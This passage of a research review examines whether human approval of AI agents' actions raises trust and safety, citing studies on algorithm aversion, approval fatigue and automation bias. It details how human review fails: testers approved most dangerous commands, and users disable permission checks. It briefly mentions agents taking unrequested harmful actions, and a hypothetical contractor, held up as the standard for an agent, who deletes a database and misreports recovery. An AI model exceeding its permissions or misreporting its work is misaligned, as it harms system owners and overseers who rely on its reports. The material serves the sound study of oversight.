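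### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that members of the public often trusted algorithms more than people. Participants received advice on numerical questions, such as how popular a song would become or how attracted two people would be to each other, and followed it more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Researchers who were asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

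The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Collins suggests that this explains much of the conflict with the 2015 experiments, because some apparent aversion to algorithms may be aversion to anyone else's advice. The preference also depends on the type of question. Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's.

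Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than members of the public did, which reduced their accuracy. Customers of network agents are more like these professionals than like the general public, so the engineers who know a network best may be the slowest to accept good advice about it. But they may also have information that the algorithm lacks. Irlenbusch cites a study in which people improved loan decisions by correcting bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information about the case.

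More recent work also casts doubt on a general aversion to algorithms. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) asked participants to judge whether answers to five economic questions were correct. Some participants learned that human economists had written the answers, and others that AI chatbots had. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. People may have become used to AI since 2015, but the studies used different tasks, so comparing them cannot show whether attitudes changed. Judging a written answer is also much less risky than giving an AI agent access to a live system.

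### Objections of principle

Some people would object to an agent even if it never made a mistake. Irlenbusch cites Hannon, Ciriello and Gal (2024) for the view that resistance to AI can be principled, based on human agency, dignity or duties that hold whatever the results. On this view, refusing a better-performing system is not always irrational, because people can reasonably care about more than performance.

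When a power grid runs short of electricity, the operator may have to cut off some districts to keep the rest running. An engineer might believe that a person should decide who loses power and be able to justify the decision to the people affected. Evidence that an agent would choose slightly better does not answer that objection. The same engineer would probably not object to an agent adjusting the cooling in a data centre, because nobody there has a claim to a human decision.

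Some experimental evidence suggests that people care about how a decision is made as well as who makes it. Dargnies and colleagues asked people in the role of workers whether an algorithm or a manager should decide if they were hired. When the algorithm took their gender into account, 47 percent chose it, compared with 59 percent when it did not. Self-interest also played a part, since workers leaned towards whichever method they expected to favour their own gender.

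People can also use a principle to excuse an ordinary dislike of machines. One check is whether they apply it consistently. If the grid engineer already accepts a computer program that cuts off districts in a fixed rotation, they would have to explain why an agent is different. A good answer might be that people approved the rotation in advance, whereas the agent would make its own choice at the time.

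### A test for bias

Customers can examine an objection by asking whether it would also apply to a human contractor with the same record as the agent and the same power to cause damage. They can also ask whether the objection weakens when they see the agent's record beside their own staff's.

The comparison is fair only if the imaginary contractor is like the agent in every other relevant way. The telephone company's contractor would have the same access to routers, would pay at most a year's fees for an outage, and might make the same mistake at hundreds of other companies in the same week. Many firms would object to such a contractor, which suggests that some of their distrust of agents has little to do with agents being machines.

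In Antoniou's economic model, a person approves a piece of work if its expected quality is at least *c*, a threshold that is higher if the person dislikes whoever or whatever produced it. Someone may therefore reject a machine's work because they expect low quality or because their *c* for machines is high. Better information can correct their expectation of quality but not their threshold.

| Would the customer object to the contractor? | Does the objection weaken when the customer compares the records? | Likely explanation |
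|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | A mistaken or untested belief about machines |
| No | No | A dislike of machines, or a principle |
| Yes | Yes | A mistaken or untested belief about the customer's own staff |
| Yes | No | A risk that the records do not settle, or a reluctance to delegate to anyone |

How the records are presented affects the customer's choice. The participants who watched 15 of the model's predictions beside their own saw the comparison as a series of individual errors, which made them less likely to choose the better forecaster. A fairer display would give totals, such as the number of outages per 1,000 changes of the same kind. Even totals do not persuade everyone, since between a quarter and two fifths of the students in the two German experiments chose the human after reading the odds.

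A customer might distrust an agent because it got a repair wrong last month. A company would not normally dismiss a contractor over one bad repair in several hundred if its own engineers did worse. If it would dismiss an agent with the same record, it is probably showing the bias that Dietvorst and colleagues found. Rejecting an agent because another company's chatbot made a mistake is even harder to defend, yet reports of such mistakes seem to have influenced the data centre operators in Uptime's survey. However, the kind of error also matters. A company would dismiss a contractor who deleted a production database during a freeze and then wrongly told the owner that the data could not be recovered, however good the contractor's average record was.

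The worry that an agent could bring down the whole network is well founded. A company would have the same worry about a contractor, and few companies would give a newcomer unrestricted access to the core routers. Comparing average success rates should not remove the worry, because a few thousand good repairs are weak evidence about a failure that might happen once in 10,000. The customer would need evidence about that particular kind of failure, or a way to limit the damage.

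The objection *"Our engineers know this network better"* could be made to any outsider, so it does not come from a prejudice against machines. But it is a factual claim that the company can check against its records. The objection holds if the engineers cause fewer outages than the agent when handling the same kinds of fault. Otherwise, the company is overrating its engineers, as the managers overrated their own hiring decisions. The company may also find that the engineers are better with unfamiliar faults and the agent with routine ones, in which case the objection holds only for unfamiliar faults.

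### From forecasts to agents

The forecasting experiments are better evidence of how people judge machines than of whether a particular customer is wrong to distrust an agent. In the laboratory, a bad prediction cost the participant a dollar or less and had no effect on the next one. Participants who rejected the more accurate forecaster lost money on average. But a customer who rejects an agent with a higher success rate may be avoiding a rare disaster.

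The participants also had better evidence than customers do. The students in Filiz and colleagues' study knew the exact odds, and the statistical model in the 2015 experiments did not change, whereas a vendor may replace an agent's underlying model several times a year. Participants in the 2015 experiments thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, and they were right, because the model was a fixed formula. It is less clear whether people are better at this than agents, because a vendor can correct a fault in every copy of an agent at once but can also introduce a new fault into every copy.

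Errors are also easier to see in a forecasting task, where participants learned the right answer after each practice prediction, than in an agent's work. An agent's mistake may go unnoticed for weeks, as OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal did. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms if they had not seen the algorithms err. A customer with poor monitoring may therefore trust an agent too much, then overreact when a failure becomes visible.

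The experiments also usually made people choose either the human or the machine for the whole task. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its results even slightly, and companies can divide the work in many more ways. An engineer who would refuse to let an agent run the entire network may be willing to let it restart one failed router.

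## Does a human in the loop make people more willing to accept the agent?

In most experiments, people accept an AI system more readily when a person keeps some control over it. The gain is often only a few percentage points, and people usually care more about the system's accuracy, its cost and the harm it does. Human control seems to matter most when an outcome is uncertain or hard to measure. But none of these experiments studied practicing engineers working with an agent on a live network.

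Cisco's survey suggested a much larger gain, because most respondents who accepted autonomy did so only if a person approved the AI's actions. But they gave up nothing by asking for approval. An experiment can instead vary only the level of human control, or make people choose between control and something else they want.

Who has control also matters. In some experiments, participants have it themselves, as the on-call engineer would. In others, they learn that someone else has it, as the telephone company's executives and callers would.

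### Control over one's own decision

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people choose an algorithm more often when they can change its answer. They asked 292 people, just over half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, and could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction.

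Participants made four sets of five predictions, and before each set they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. Sele and Chugunova told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected the estimates so that the two differed by at most two percentiles. Participants therefore had no reason to prefer either source for its accuracy.

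A randomly chosen group of 108 participants had to submit the estimate they received unchanged, and they chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time. The other 184 could adjust the estimate freely before submitting it, and they chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often. They also rated their confidence in their predictions at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 in the first group.

The 7-point gain shows only that people moved from a human adviser to an algorithm, because everyone had to take an estimate from one or the other. Engineers more often choose between using an agent and doing the work themselves. The people who could adjust estimates also knew that 40 percent of the time the estimates would come from the source they had not chosen, so their choice mattered less. The gain is also uncertain, because its published significance level is about what one gets by treating each person's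 four choices as independent, even though some people chose the algorithm every time.

In this experiment, letting people adjust the algorithm's estimates made them more willing to use it and more confident in the results, but it made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles among people who had to submit the estimates unchanged and 18.0 among those who could adjust them. Participants changed 60 percent of the least accurate estimates and 64 percent of the rest, and they made smaller changes to the least accurate ones. They had little chance of doing better, because they had the same nine facts as the model and received no feedback. An engineer reviewing a repair, by contrast, may know something the agent does not.

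Approving an action is a simpler form of control than adjusting it. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) compared how much people value being able to approve an action with how much they value a better result. In their first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between an algorithm and a human expert. Each offered an expected return of either 3 or 21 percent, and each either moved the money automatically or made a recommendation and waited for permission.

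Participants rated their choice from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The average rose from 3.5 to 4.0 when the algorithm waited for permission, and from 2.6 to 5.0 when it offered the higher return, an increase nearly five times as large.

In a second experiment, 210 people invested £1 that the researchers had given them. The expected return mattered almost as much as before, but having the final say had no clear effect. This is weak evidence that people stop caring about control when the consequences are real, because participants could lose only that £1. A company that could lose $2 million in an outage has much more reason to want a veto.

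The third experiment, with another 210 people, was about choosing a partner for a date. Here the final say had a larger effect than accuracy. It raised the algorithm's average score from 2.7 to 4.4, while increasing the accuracy of its matches from 75 to 95 percent raised the score from 2.9 to 4.2. Schaap and Bosse suggest that people judge an investment by its profit but have no equally clear measure for a date, and that a bad match may feel more personal.

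Most network repairs are more like the investment, because engineers can measure whether service has returned. Deciding which districts lose electricity in a shortage is more like the date, because people may disagree about what counts as a good result. Having the final say may therefore matter more to a grid operator making that decision than to a telephone company restarting a router.

Just seeing a decision in advance may also make people more willing to accept the agent. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023) describes an earlier study by the same research group, with more than 1,000 participants. People were more likely to accept an investment algorithm if they could see its choices before it invested the money than if they could not.

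### When somebody else has the final say

Most people who depend on a critical system will never approve an agent's actions themselves, and at best they know that an engineer does. The experiment closest to their situation took place at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering whether to offer customers investments in personal loans.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model on about a million past loans, then showed its risk ratings to 27 of the bank's advisers, who had the final say over whether to recommend each loan. The advisers' recommendations matched the AI's 70 percent of the time and were about as accurate as the AI's.

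Next, 130 customers in two branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, once before receiving advice and once after. The researchers randomly told them that the advice came from an AI, a banker, or a banker working with an AI. Some customers, chosen by lottery, received the proceeds of one of their decisions.

Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice if a banker had worked with the AI than if it came from the AI alone, after adjusting for differences in the advice on some loans. For the four loans where the advice was identical, customers followed it 79 percent of the time with a banker involved and 68 percent without one.

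The banker's involvement had the most effect on the riskier loans, where it increased agreement with the advice by 21 points. For the safer loans the increase was 9 points, which could have been due to chance. If the same holds for agents, people will want a human in the loop most in critical systems.

Customers followed the advice about as often when the researchers attributed it to a banker alone, so the banker's appeal was probably not that combining human and machine skills seemed to make the advice better. Yang and colleagues then ran an online version in which everyone received the same advice, with a stated accuracy of 70 percent. The 87 people they analyzed followed the advice in 71 percent of final decisions when a banker was involved and 65 percent when one was not. That difference alone could be chance, but it became clearer when the researchers accounted for other differences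 between participants. The main reason appeared to be emotional trust, meaning that people felt more comfortable relying on the adviser.

This reassurance helped the bank's customers, who earned more by following the advice more closely because it was right for seven of the ten loans. But Yang and colleagues warn that if the AI is unreliable, a banker's involvement could lead people to follow bad advice.

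Other studies also found that people affected by a decision are reassured when a professional is involved. *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (Aoki, 2021) found that this assurance raised trust in nursing care plans that AI had helped to prepare. *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni and Bonezzi, 2019) found that resistance to medical AI disappeared when the AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it. In NYU Stern's summary of the research, Bonezzi recommends that doctors check and endorse an AI system's recommendations.

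However, an AI that only supports a doctor's decision has lost most of its autonomy. If the telephone company uses its agent this way, the engineer still has to get up at 2 a.m. to make the repair. People's acceptance of an AI adviser is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept an agent.

People's resistance to medical AI also has limits. *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) argues that people weigh this resistance against the system's other features, in response to critics who asked whether it outweighed them all. If so, people could accept a sufficiently better system even without a doctor involved.

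How closely the professional is involved may also matter. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes a study that compared cases where a doctor reviewed the AI's result with cases where the doctor made an independent assessment and used the AI's contribution as part of it. Participants held the hospital less responsible and were less likely to say they would complain when the doctor made an independent assessment.

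An engineer who approves the agent's plan is reviewing a finished result. If the same pattern holds for networks, an approval step will protect the telephone company from blame less than an engineer's own diagnosis would. But the study measured blame and intended complaints, and people might accept an arrangement beforehand and still complain about it after a failure.

### Autonomy, precision and civilian deaths

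In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, tested how professionals judge AI in a setting where errors kill people. The participants were senior officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the military will choose its future generals and admirals from this group.

The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale from "strong distrust" to "strong trust". The versions varied at random in nine ways, including purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and who regulated the technology. Because the features vary independently in this kind of study, called a conjoint experiment, the researcher can compare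 the average rating of the autonomous versions with that of the others, and differences in the remaining features should roughly cancel out.

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.59 for full autonomy and 0.68 for "mixed-initiative" systems, which leave people some control. Trust in manually operated systems fell between the two, and Lushenko found that it differed significantly from both.

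The officers therefore did not want as much human control as possible. Lushenko interprets this as a tension over how much oversight is appropriate. One possible reason is that operating a system manually loses some of the advantages of AI. Even fully autonomous systems scored above the midpoint of the scale, although one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

| Change in the system | Change in trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
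|---|---|
| Civilian deaths rise from 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 |
| Precision rises from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| International regulation replaces no regulation | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy replaces mixed control | −0.09 |
| The purpose changes from strikes to collecting intelligence | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission rises from medium to high | +0.05 |

One step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25, so full autonomy lowered trust by about a third of a step and the highest number of civilian deaths by about one and a quarter steps. If these effects are additive, officers would trust a fully autonomous system with maximum precision about as much as a moderately precise one under mixed control.

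But the officers in Lushenko's study judged autonomy partly by the task, as did the data centre operators in Uptime's surveys. The combination of full autonomy and strikes lowered the officers' trust by 0.12. One officer wanted precision above 95 percent from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". Mixed control tended to raise trust when the AI collected intelligence, relayed communications or protected troops.

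Regulation mattered about as much as autonomy. Average trust was almost the same under American regulation (0.66) as under international regulation (0.67), although Lushenko emphasises international rules. The officers seem to have cared more that some outside authority set rules than which one did. Those who favoured congressional approval of military AI also tended to trust it more, though this link was only marginally significant. Lushenko suggests that approval from politicians may help protect commanders from blame when something goes wrong.

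The type of AI in Lushenko's study is open to interpretation. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI that helps leaders make strategic decisions, but the scenario described a technology used on the battlefield. This makes the experiment more relevant to agents, because the officers were judging systems that act. The random combinations also produced odd cases, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. The officers answered a questionnaire, without the fatigue and anxiety of a real crisis.

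### Approval beforehand or appeal afterwards

When a government uses AI to decide whether someone gets a permit, a human can take part before the decision or hear an appeal afterwards. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) included both in a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in the United Kingdom in December 2019. Participants chose between pairs of AI-assisted systems for issuing work visas or parking permits. The rules left officials little discretion over some parking permits and a great deal over others.

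The table gives the change in the chance that people chose a system, in percentage points.

| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| The cost of each application rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| People can no longer appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Information about the algorithm is no longer available | −3 | −5 | −3 |
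| The human share of the decision rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

The gain from human involvement was small in every case, and it could have been zero for parking permits where officials had much discretion. For those permits, people slightly preferred a 25 percent human share to none, but a larger share brought no clear benefit. They may have worried that officials would use their discretion unfairly, but the experiment did not test this.

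For visas, raising human involvement from none to 75 percent increased support about as much as making the algorithm five percentage points more accurate. Human involvement also did little to make up for a system's other faults. People disliked inaccurate systems and systems that allowed no appeal about as much whether or not officials took part in the decisions.

People who preferred dealing with officials to using an app cared more about human involvement. Their support for a visa system rose from 47 to 54 percent as human involvement rose from none to 75 percent. An average effect of a few points can therefore hide a group that cares considerably more.

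The right to appeal mattered more than the human share in all three cases, but the comparison is not entirely fair because participants could understand an appeal more easily than an official's role when an algorithm made "25% of the decision". The official might have approved every case, corrected some or decided the hardest ones alone.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: Ex-Post Human-in-the-Loop Appeal Process*, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023) made people choose between the two forms of oversight. In the first experiment, 295 people imagined applying for a bank loan. The options were for a person to review the decision before the applicant received it or to hear an appeal afterwards. When an algorithm made the initial decision, people preferred the review beforehand.

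In the second experiment, with 974 people, the researchers told some participants that a human revision could help them but could also turn a favourable decision into an unfavourable one. This explanation shifted people slightly towards appeals. Part of the original preference may therefore have come from people assuming that a human reviewer would favour the applicant.

These results are compatible with those of Horvath and colleagues. People can prefer a review beforehand when they may have only one form of oversight, and still object strongly when a system offers no appeal. Appeals also suit permits better than network repairs, because someone wrongly refused a permit can usually get it later, but an appeal cannot help a caller who could not reach an ambulance during an outage.

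### Which role helps most

None of these experiments compared approving, adjusting, stopping and appealing with one another, and they used different scales, so we can't rank the four precisely. The table compares the effects of human control and better performance in experiments that measured both.

| Experiment | Participants | Human role | Gain from the role | Gain from better performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
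| Sele and Chugunova | 292, many of them students | The participant can adjust the estimate | 7 points more choose the algorithm | Not tested |
| Schaap and Bosse, imagined investment | 211 British adults | The participant must approve | 0.5 on a 7-point scale | 2.4, for a return of 21% instead of 3% |
| Schaap and Bosse, £1 investment | 210 adults | The participant must approve | No clear effect | 2.0, for the same change |
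| Schaap and Bosse, dating | 210 adults | The participant must approve | 1.7 on a 7-point scale | 1.3, for accuracy of 95% instead of 75% |
| Yang and colleagues | 130 bank customers | A banker has the final say | 15.5 points more follow the advice | Not tested |
| Lushenko | Senior US officers | People keep some control | 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.11, for maximum instead of moderate precision |
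| Horvath and colleagues, visas | 2,143 UK residents | Officials make 75% of the decision | 4 points more choose the system | 18, for accuracy of 99% instead of 80% |

The evidence is strongest for giving a person the final say before the system acts. That role produced the largest gains in the table, and loan applicants preferred human involvement at that stage. Sele and Chugunova report that the ability to adjust a result also helps, and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey earlier found that even slight changes were enough. A right to appeal seems worth adding where someone can still correct the decision.

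Hardly any evidence separately addresses whether people are more willing to accept an agent when a human can stop it while it works. The mixed control in Lushenko's experiment might include this role, but the officers' ratings do not separate stopping a system from approving its actions. This gap is important because an engineer who can only stop the agent does not delay the repair the way an approval step does. Participants in the experiments also did not bear the consequences of such a delay. If Cisco's respondents had known how much longer an outage would last while the agent waited for approval, fewer of them might have insisted on approval.

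How important control looks relative to performance depends partly on the numbers the researchers chose. Schaap and Bosse offered returns as different as 3 and 21 percent, and few companies choosing between two agents will find so large a difference. If they had offered 9 and 11 percent, having the final say would probably have looked much more important. Similarly, the highest number of civilian deaths dominated Lushenko's results partly because it was so high.

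Human control may also affect acceptance more in practice than in these experiments, because in most of them participants were told how well each system performed. A telephone company without that information may take an engineer's presence as a sign that failures will be rare, or at least that someone will notice them. If so, reliable performance records could provide some of the same reassurance without the delay.

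### From advice to agents

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of attitudes to agents, notes that in most earlier research, people made the decision themselves with help from AI. Researchers have rarely compared people's trust in an agent with their trust in a human worker, or in a team of both, doing the same job. The experiments on advice and forecasting are therefore only indirect evidence about agents in critical systems.

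The closest experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), varied how far 248 people could take part in planning and carrying out six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent first wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Taking part helped people correct some of the agent's mistakes, but it did not bring their trust into line with the agent's performance. The researchers think that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong.

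Taking part also required a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions, whereas in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people who could make changes were more confident. The amount of work involved may explain the difference. It is easy to change one number, but someone following an agent through a plan has to understand each step and may discover how much could go wrong. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, but it would be risky to assume that having to supervise an agent closely will make engineers more comfortable with it.

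People may also want to keep control of a system they already trust. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) examined 392 cases in which people rated an AI system and decided how to use it. They chose to check its work in 59 percent of cases, rejected its help in 29 percent and delegated fully in 12 percent. Even when they reported high trust, they kept control 79 percent of the time. They delegated fully despite low trust in only three cases.

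A company that requires approval for every repair may therefore trust its agent and still think human approval is worth the trouble. Some of the organisations that hesitated in Riverbed's survey are probably in this position. More evidence that the agent works well could raise their trust without leading them to drop the approval rule, especially if one bad repair could bring down the network.

A human in the loop may benefit other people more than the person who does the work. The banker reassured the bank's customers without any effort on their part. The telephone company's executives and callers would also benefit without doing the work, while the engineer would lose sleep, have to understand the agent's plan and perhaps take the blame for approving it. An approval step could therefore make the executive more willing to buy the agent but the engineer less willing to work with it. None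 of these experiments measured both effects in the same organisation.

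## Does a human in the loop also make the system safer?

An approval step makes an agent safer only if the person approving can tell a dangerous action from a harmless one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers of a coding agent each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and 86 percent approved it. An approval step can therefore reassure a company's executives while stopping few of the agent's mistakes. People catch more of these mistakes when they have time, know something the agent does not, and judge only a few important actions.

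### More requests than anyone can read

Suppose the telephone company's agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, from reading a log to restarting a router, and an engineer must approve each one. At two minutes per action, the reviews would take about 33 hours a day, so the company would need at least five people working eight-hour shifts and doing nothing else. A single engineer covering all the requests in one shift would have about 29 seconds for each, with no breaks.

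Nobody can check a diagnosis against the logs in 29 seconds. The engineer soon learns that nearly every request is harmless and starts approving them on sight. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and the company found that people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving.

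Engineers who approve actions without reading them can find it hard to notice their own habit. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, an engineer who approves everything is right 999 times out of 1,000. Until the first dangerous action, their record looks the same as a careful colleague's.

### How often people approve

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its requests for permission to take individual actions but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for a whole piece of work.

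The size of the difference suggests that many people read the plans and only glance at the requests. But most of the requests are probably for safe commands, so the 97 percent figure does not prove that people are careless. Plans are also an imperfect comparison, since a user may reject a harmless plan for being clumsy.

About 62 percent of users have also, at some point, turned off Claude Code's permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An approval rate counts only the requests that people see, so it understates how much the agent does without review.

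People give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. Experienced users automatically approved everything more often, but they did not intervene much more often. Some of that trust may be justified, because they have learned which tasks the agent handles well.

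The experiment with paid testers is more informative than these approval rates, because the researchers knew which request was dangerous. Partway through a coding session, they replaced the text of one request with a dangerous command that could not run. Testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. At two minutes per request, an engineer would reach the 50th in less than two hours.

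Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, which uses a program to block risky actions, and it stopped 89 percent of them. Testers had approved 800 of the commands that the program blocked, and had blocked only 6 of those it let through, so adding the testers to the program would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Testers were less likely to catch the commands that the program missed, blocking 5 percent of them compared with nearly 14 percent of all the commands.

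Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human review doing poorly. The testers were also working in a test environment, and an engineer whose own production database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more attentive than usual.

Results from real use also favor auto mode, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was serious enough to damage a production system. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits or tasks, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes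 to production infrastructure themselves.

Catching 13.6 percent of dangerous actions would do little to protect a customer with a lot to lose. In the earlier example of an agent that causes one $2 million outage a year, a check must stop just over 52 percent of outages for the company to break even. If its engineers did only as well as the testers, the company would be about $773,000 a year worse off than without the agent, before paying for the reviews.

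### Missing context and misplaced confidence

Sending fewer requests would give the engineer more time, but much of the evidence they see would still come from the agent. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in router A or router B, and the logs are four times as likely to look the way they do if A is at fault than if B is. After reading the logs, the engineer should be 80 percent confident that the fault is in A. The agent has read the same logs and also blames A. If the engineer treats its opinion as separate evidence of the same strength, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and the engineer becomes 94 percent confident without learning anything new. An engineer who requires 90 percent confidence before approving a repair would now approve it.

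*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyzes this mistake, called correlation neglect, in a mathematical model. More information never makes decisions worse on average for a person who weighs evidence correctly, but a person who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and their own can make worse decisions with informative AI advice than without it. An engineer can avoid the problem by checking information the agent has not used, such as readings from a separate monitoring system or a report from a technician at the site.

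People may also follow the agent when their own evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias. In *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands*, a note for the Uptime Institute, Weinschenk (2026) suggests that this bias can grow when an AI tool explains its answer, and that staff may associate a standard format with authoritative training material. An agent's repair plan is likely to have both an explanation and a standard format. Weinschenk also describes Australian research in which pilots who trusted AI more were slower to override an automated system, even when the aircraft was at risk of collision.

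Two incidents in March 2026 show that a person with full control can still cause harm by following an AI's advice. At Meta, an engineer followed an AI system's technical advice without checking it properly and exposed sensitive internal data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. At Amazon, an engineer caused an outage by following advice that an AI tool had based on an outdated source. The AI only gave advice in both cases, so these engineers had more control than someone who approves an agent's plan.

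This problem is older than AI. Weinschenk compares the two cases with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where staff trusted a faulty panel light without checking the equipment. Their attempted fix led to a partial meltdown.

### Fading skill

Engineers learn to judge repairs mainly by making them, and a successful agent leaves them far fewer to make. If an agent resolves more than 90% of familiar faults by itself, as Malik's system does, an engineer who used to repair 100 of them a year will repair fewer than ten, but will still have to recognise a bad repair when the agent proposes one.

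Weinschenk cites a large study in which doctors who had been using AI became significantly worse over three months at detecting abnormalities without it. Data centre managers have also told Uptime about cases not involving AI, in which staff concentrated so hard on scanning QR codes that they overlooked visible fuel leaks and swelling batteries that gave off a smell. Weinschenk acknowledges that there is little direct research on skill decay in data centres, so most of the evidence comes from medicine and aviation.

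New staff may never acquire the skill. If an AI system guides them through each task, a company can train them faster, but they spend less time with experienced colleagues. As a result, only a few senior people may understand how the whole site works, and they will eventually leave.

An approval step could therefore work well in its first year and poorly in its fifth, even if the written procedure stays the same. Bertheussen and Johnsen (2025) similarly warn that in safety-critical industries, it becomes harder for people to intervene as automation and complexity increase. Weinschenk recommends holding regular manual drills for staff at every skill level and involving junior employees in writing procedures. However, drills take time, because people must practise work that the agent could do faster.

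### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people and AI working together with each working alone. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, much as an engineer does with an agent's plan.

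Combinations of people and AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. If results follow a bell curve, the average combined result falls at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results.

Whether combining people with AI helped depended strongly on which was better at the task. When people were better, the two together beat either one alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

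Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. The researchers think that people who are good at a task are better at deciding when to trust the AI.

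If the same is true of network repairs, human approval will improve accuracy while the engineers are better than the agent and reduce it once the agent is better. A company might introduce an approval rule for good reasons, but the rule could do more harm than good after a few upgrades to the agent's model. The company would notice only if it kept comparing the engineers with the agent.

The pattern also appears in studies of generative AI, the type that includes the language models behind most agents. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and its October 2026 update covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results also allowed a comparison with the AI alone, and in these the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the person or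 the AI alone, whichever did better. The margins of error of the 2024 and 2026 estimates overlap, so there is no clear evidence that the shortfall has grown. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed errors made by the AI agents.

These averages do not show whether a critical system needs a human reviewer. Most of the experiments count a disastrous mistake the same as any other wrong answer, but the telephone company might accept many slightly worse repairs to prevent one national outage. The comparison with the better performer also assumes that the company knows which one is better, and many companies have never measured this.

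### When reviewers ignore the AI

People can also make a human-AI combination worse by giving the AI too little weight. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2023), in *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence*, planned a trial at Lead for Ghana, a non-profit that recruits teachers. They randomly assigned applications to human evaluators alone, to evaluators assisted by OpenAI's GPT-4, or to GPT-4 alone. Assisted evaluators first entered their own scores, then saw the AI's scores and could revise theirs. For some applications, they also saw the AI's reasons.

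Awuah and colleagues (2026) found that full automation raised hiring success by 11 percentage points, or 73 percent, compared with human evaluators alone. This implies a rise from about 15 to about 26 percent. Giving evaluators the AI's scores brought no improvement, because they systematically disregarded its recommendations. They thought the AI could not recognise the signs of a good teacher.

These evaluators made the opposite mistake to Anthropic's testers. Scoring each application first may have protected them from automation bias but also made them reluctant to change their minds. The trial did not compare this procedure with one that showed the AI's score first, so it cannot show whether the order mattered. Mistakes are also easier to correct in hiring than in network repair, because an organisation can still reject a weak candidate at interview. An engineer who rejects good repairs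 will prolong outages, so reviewers can do harm even if they never approve a bad action.

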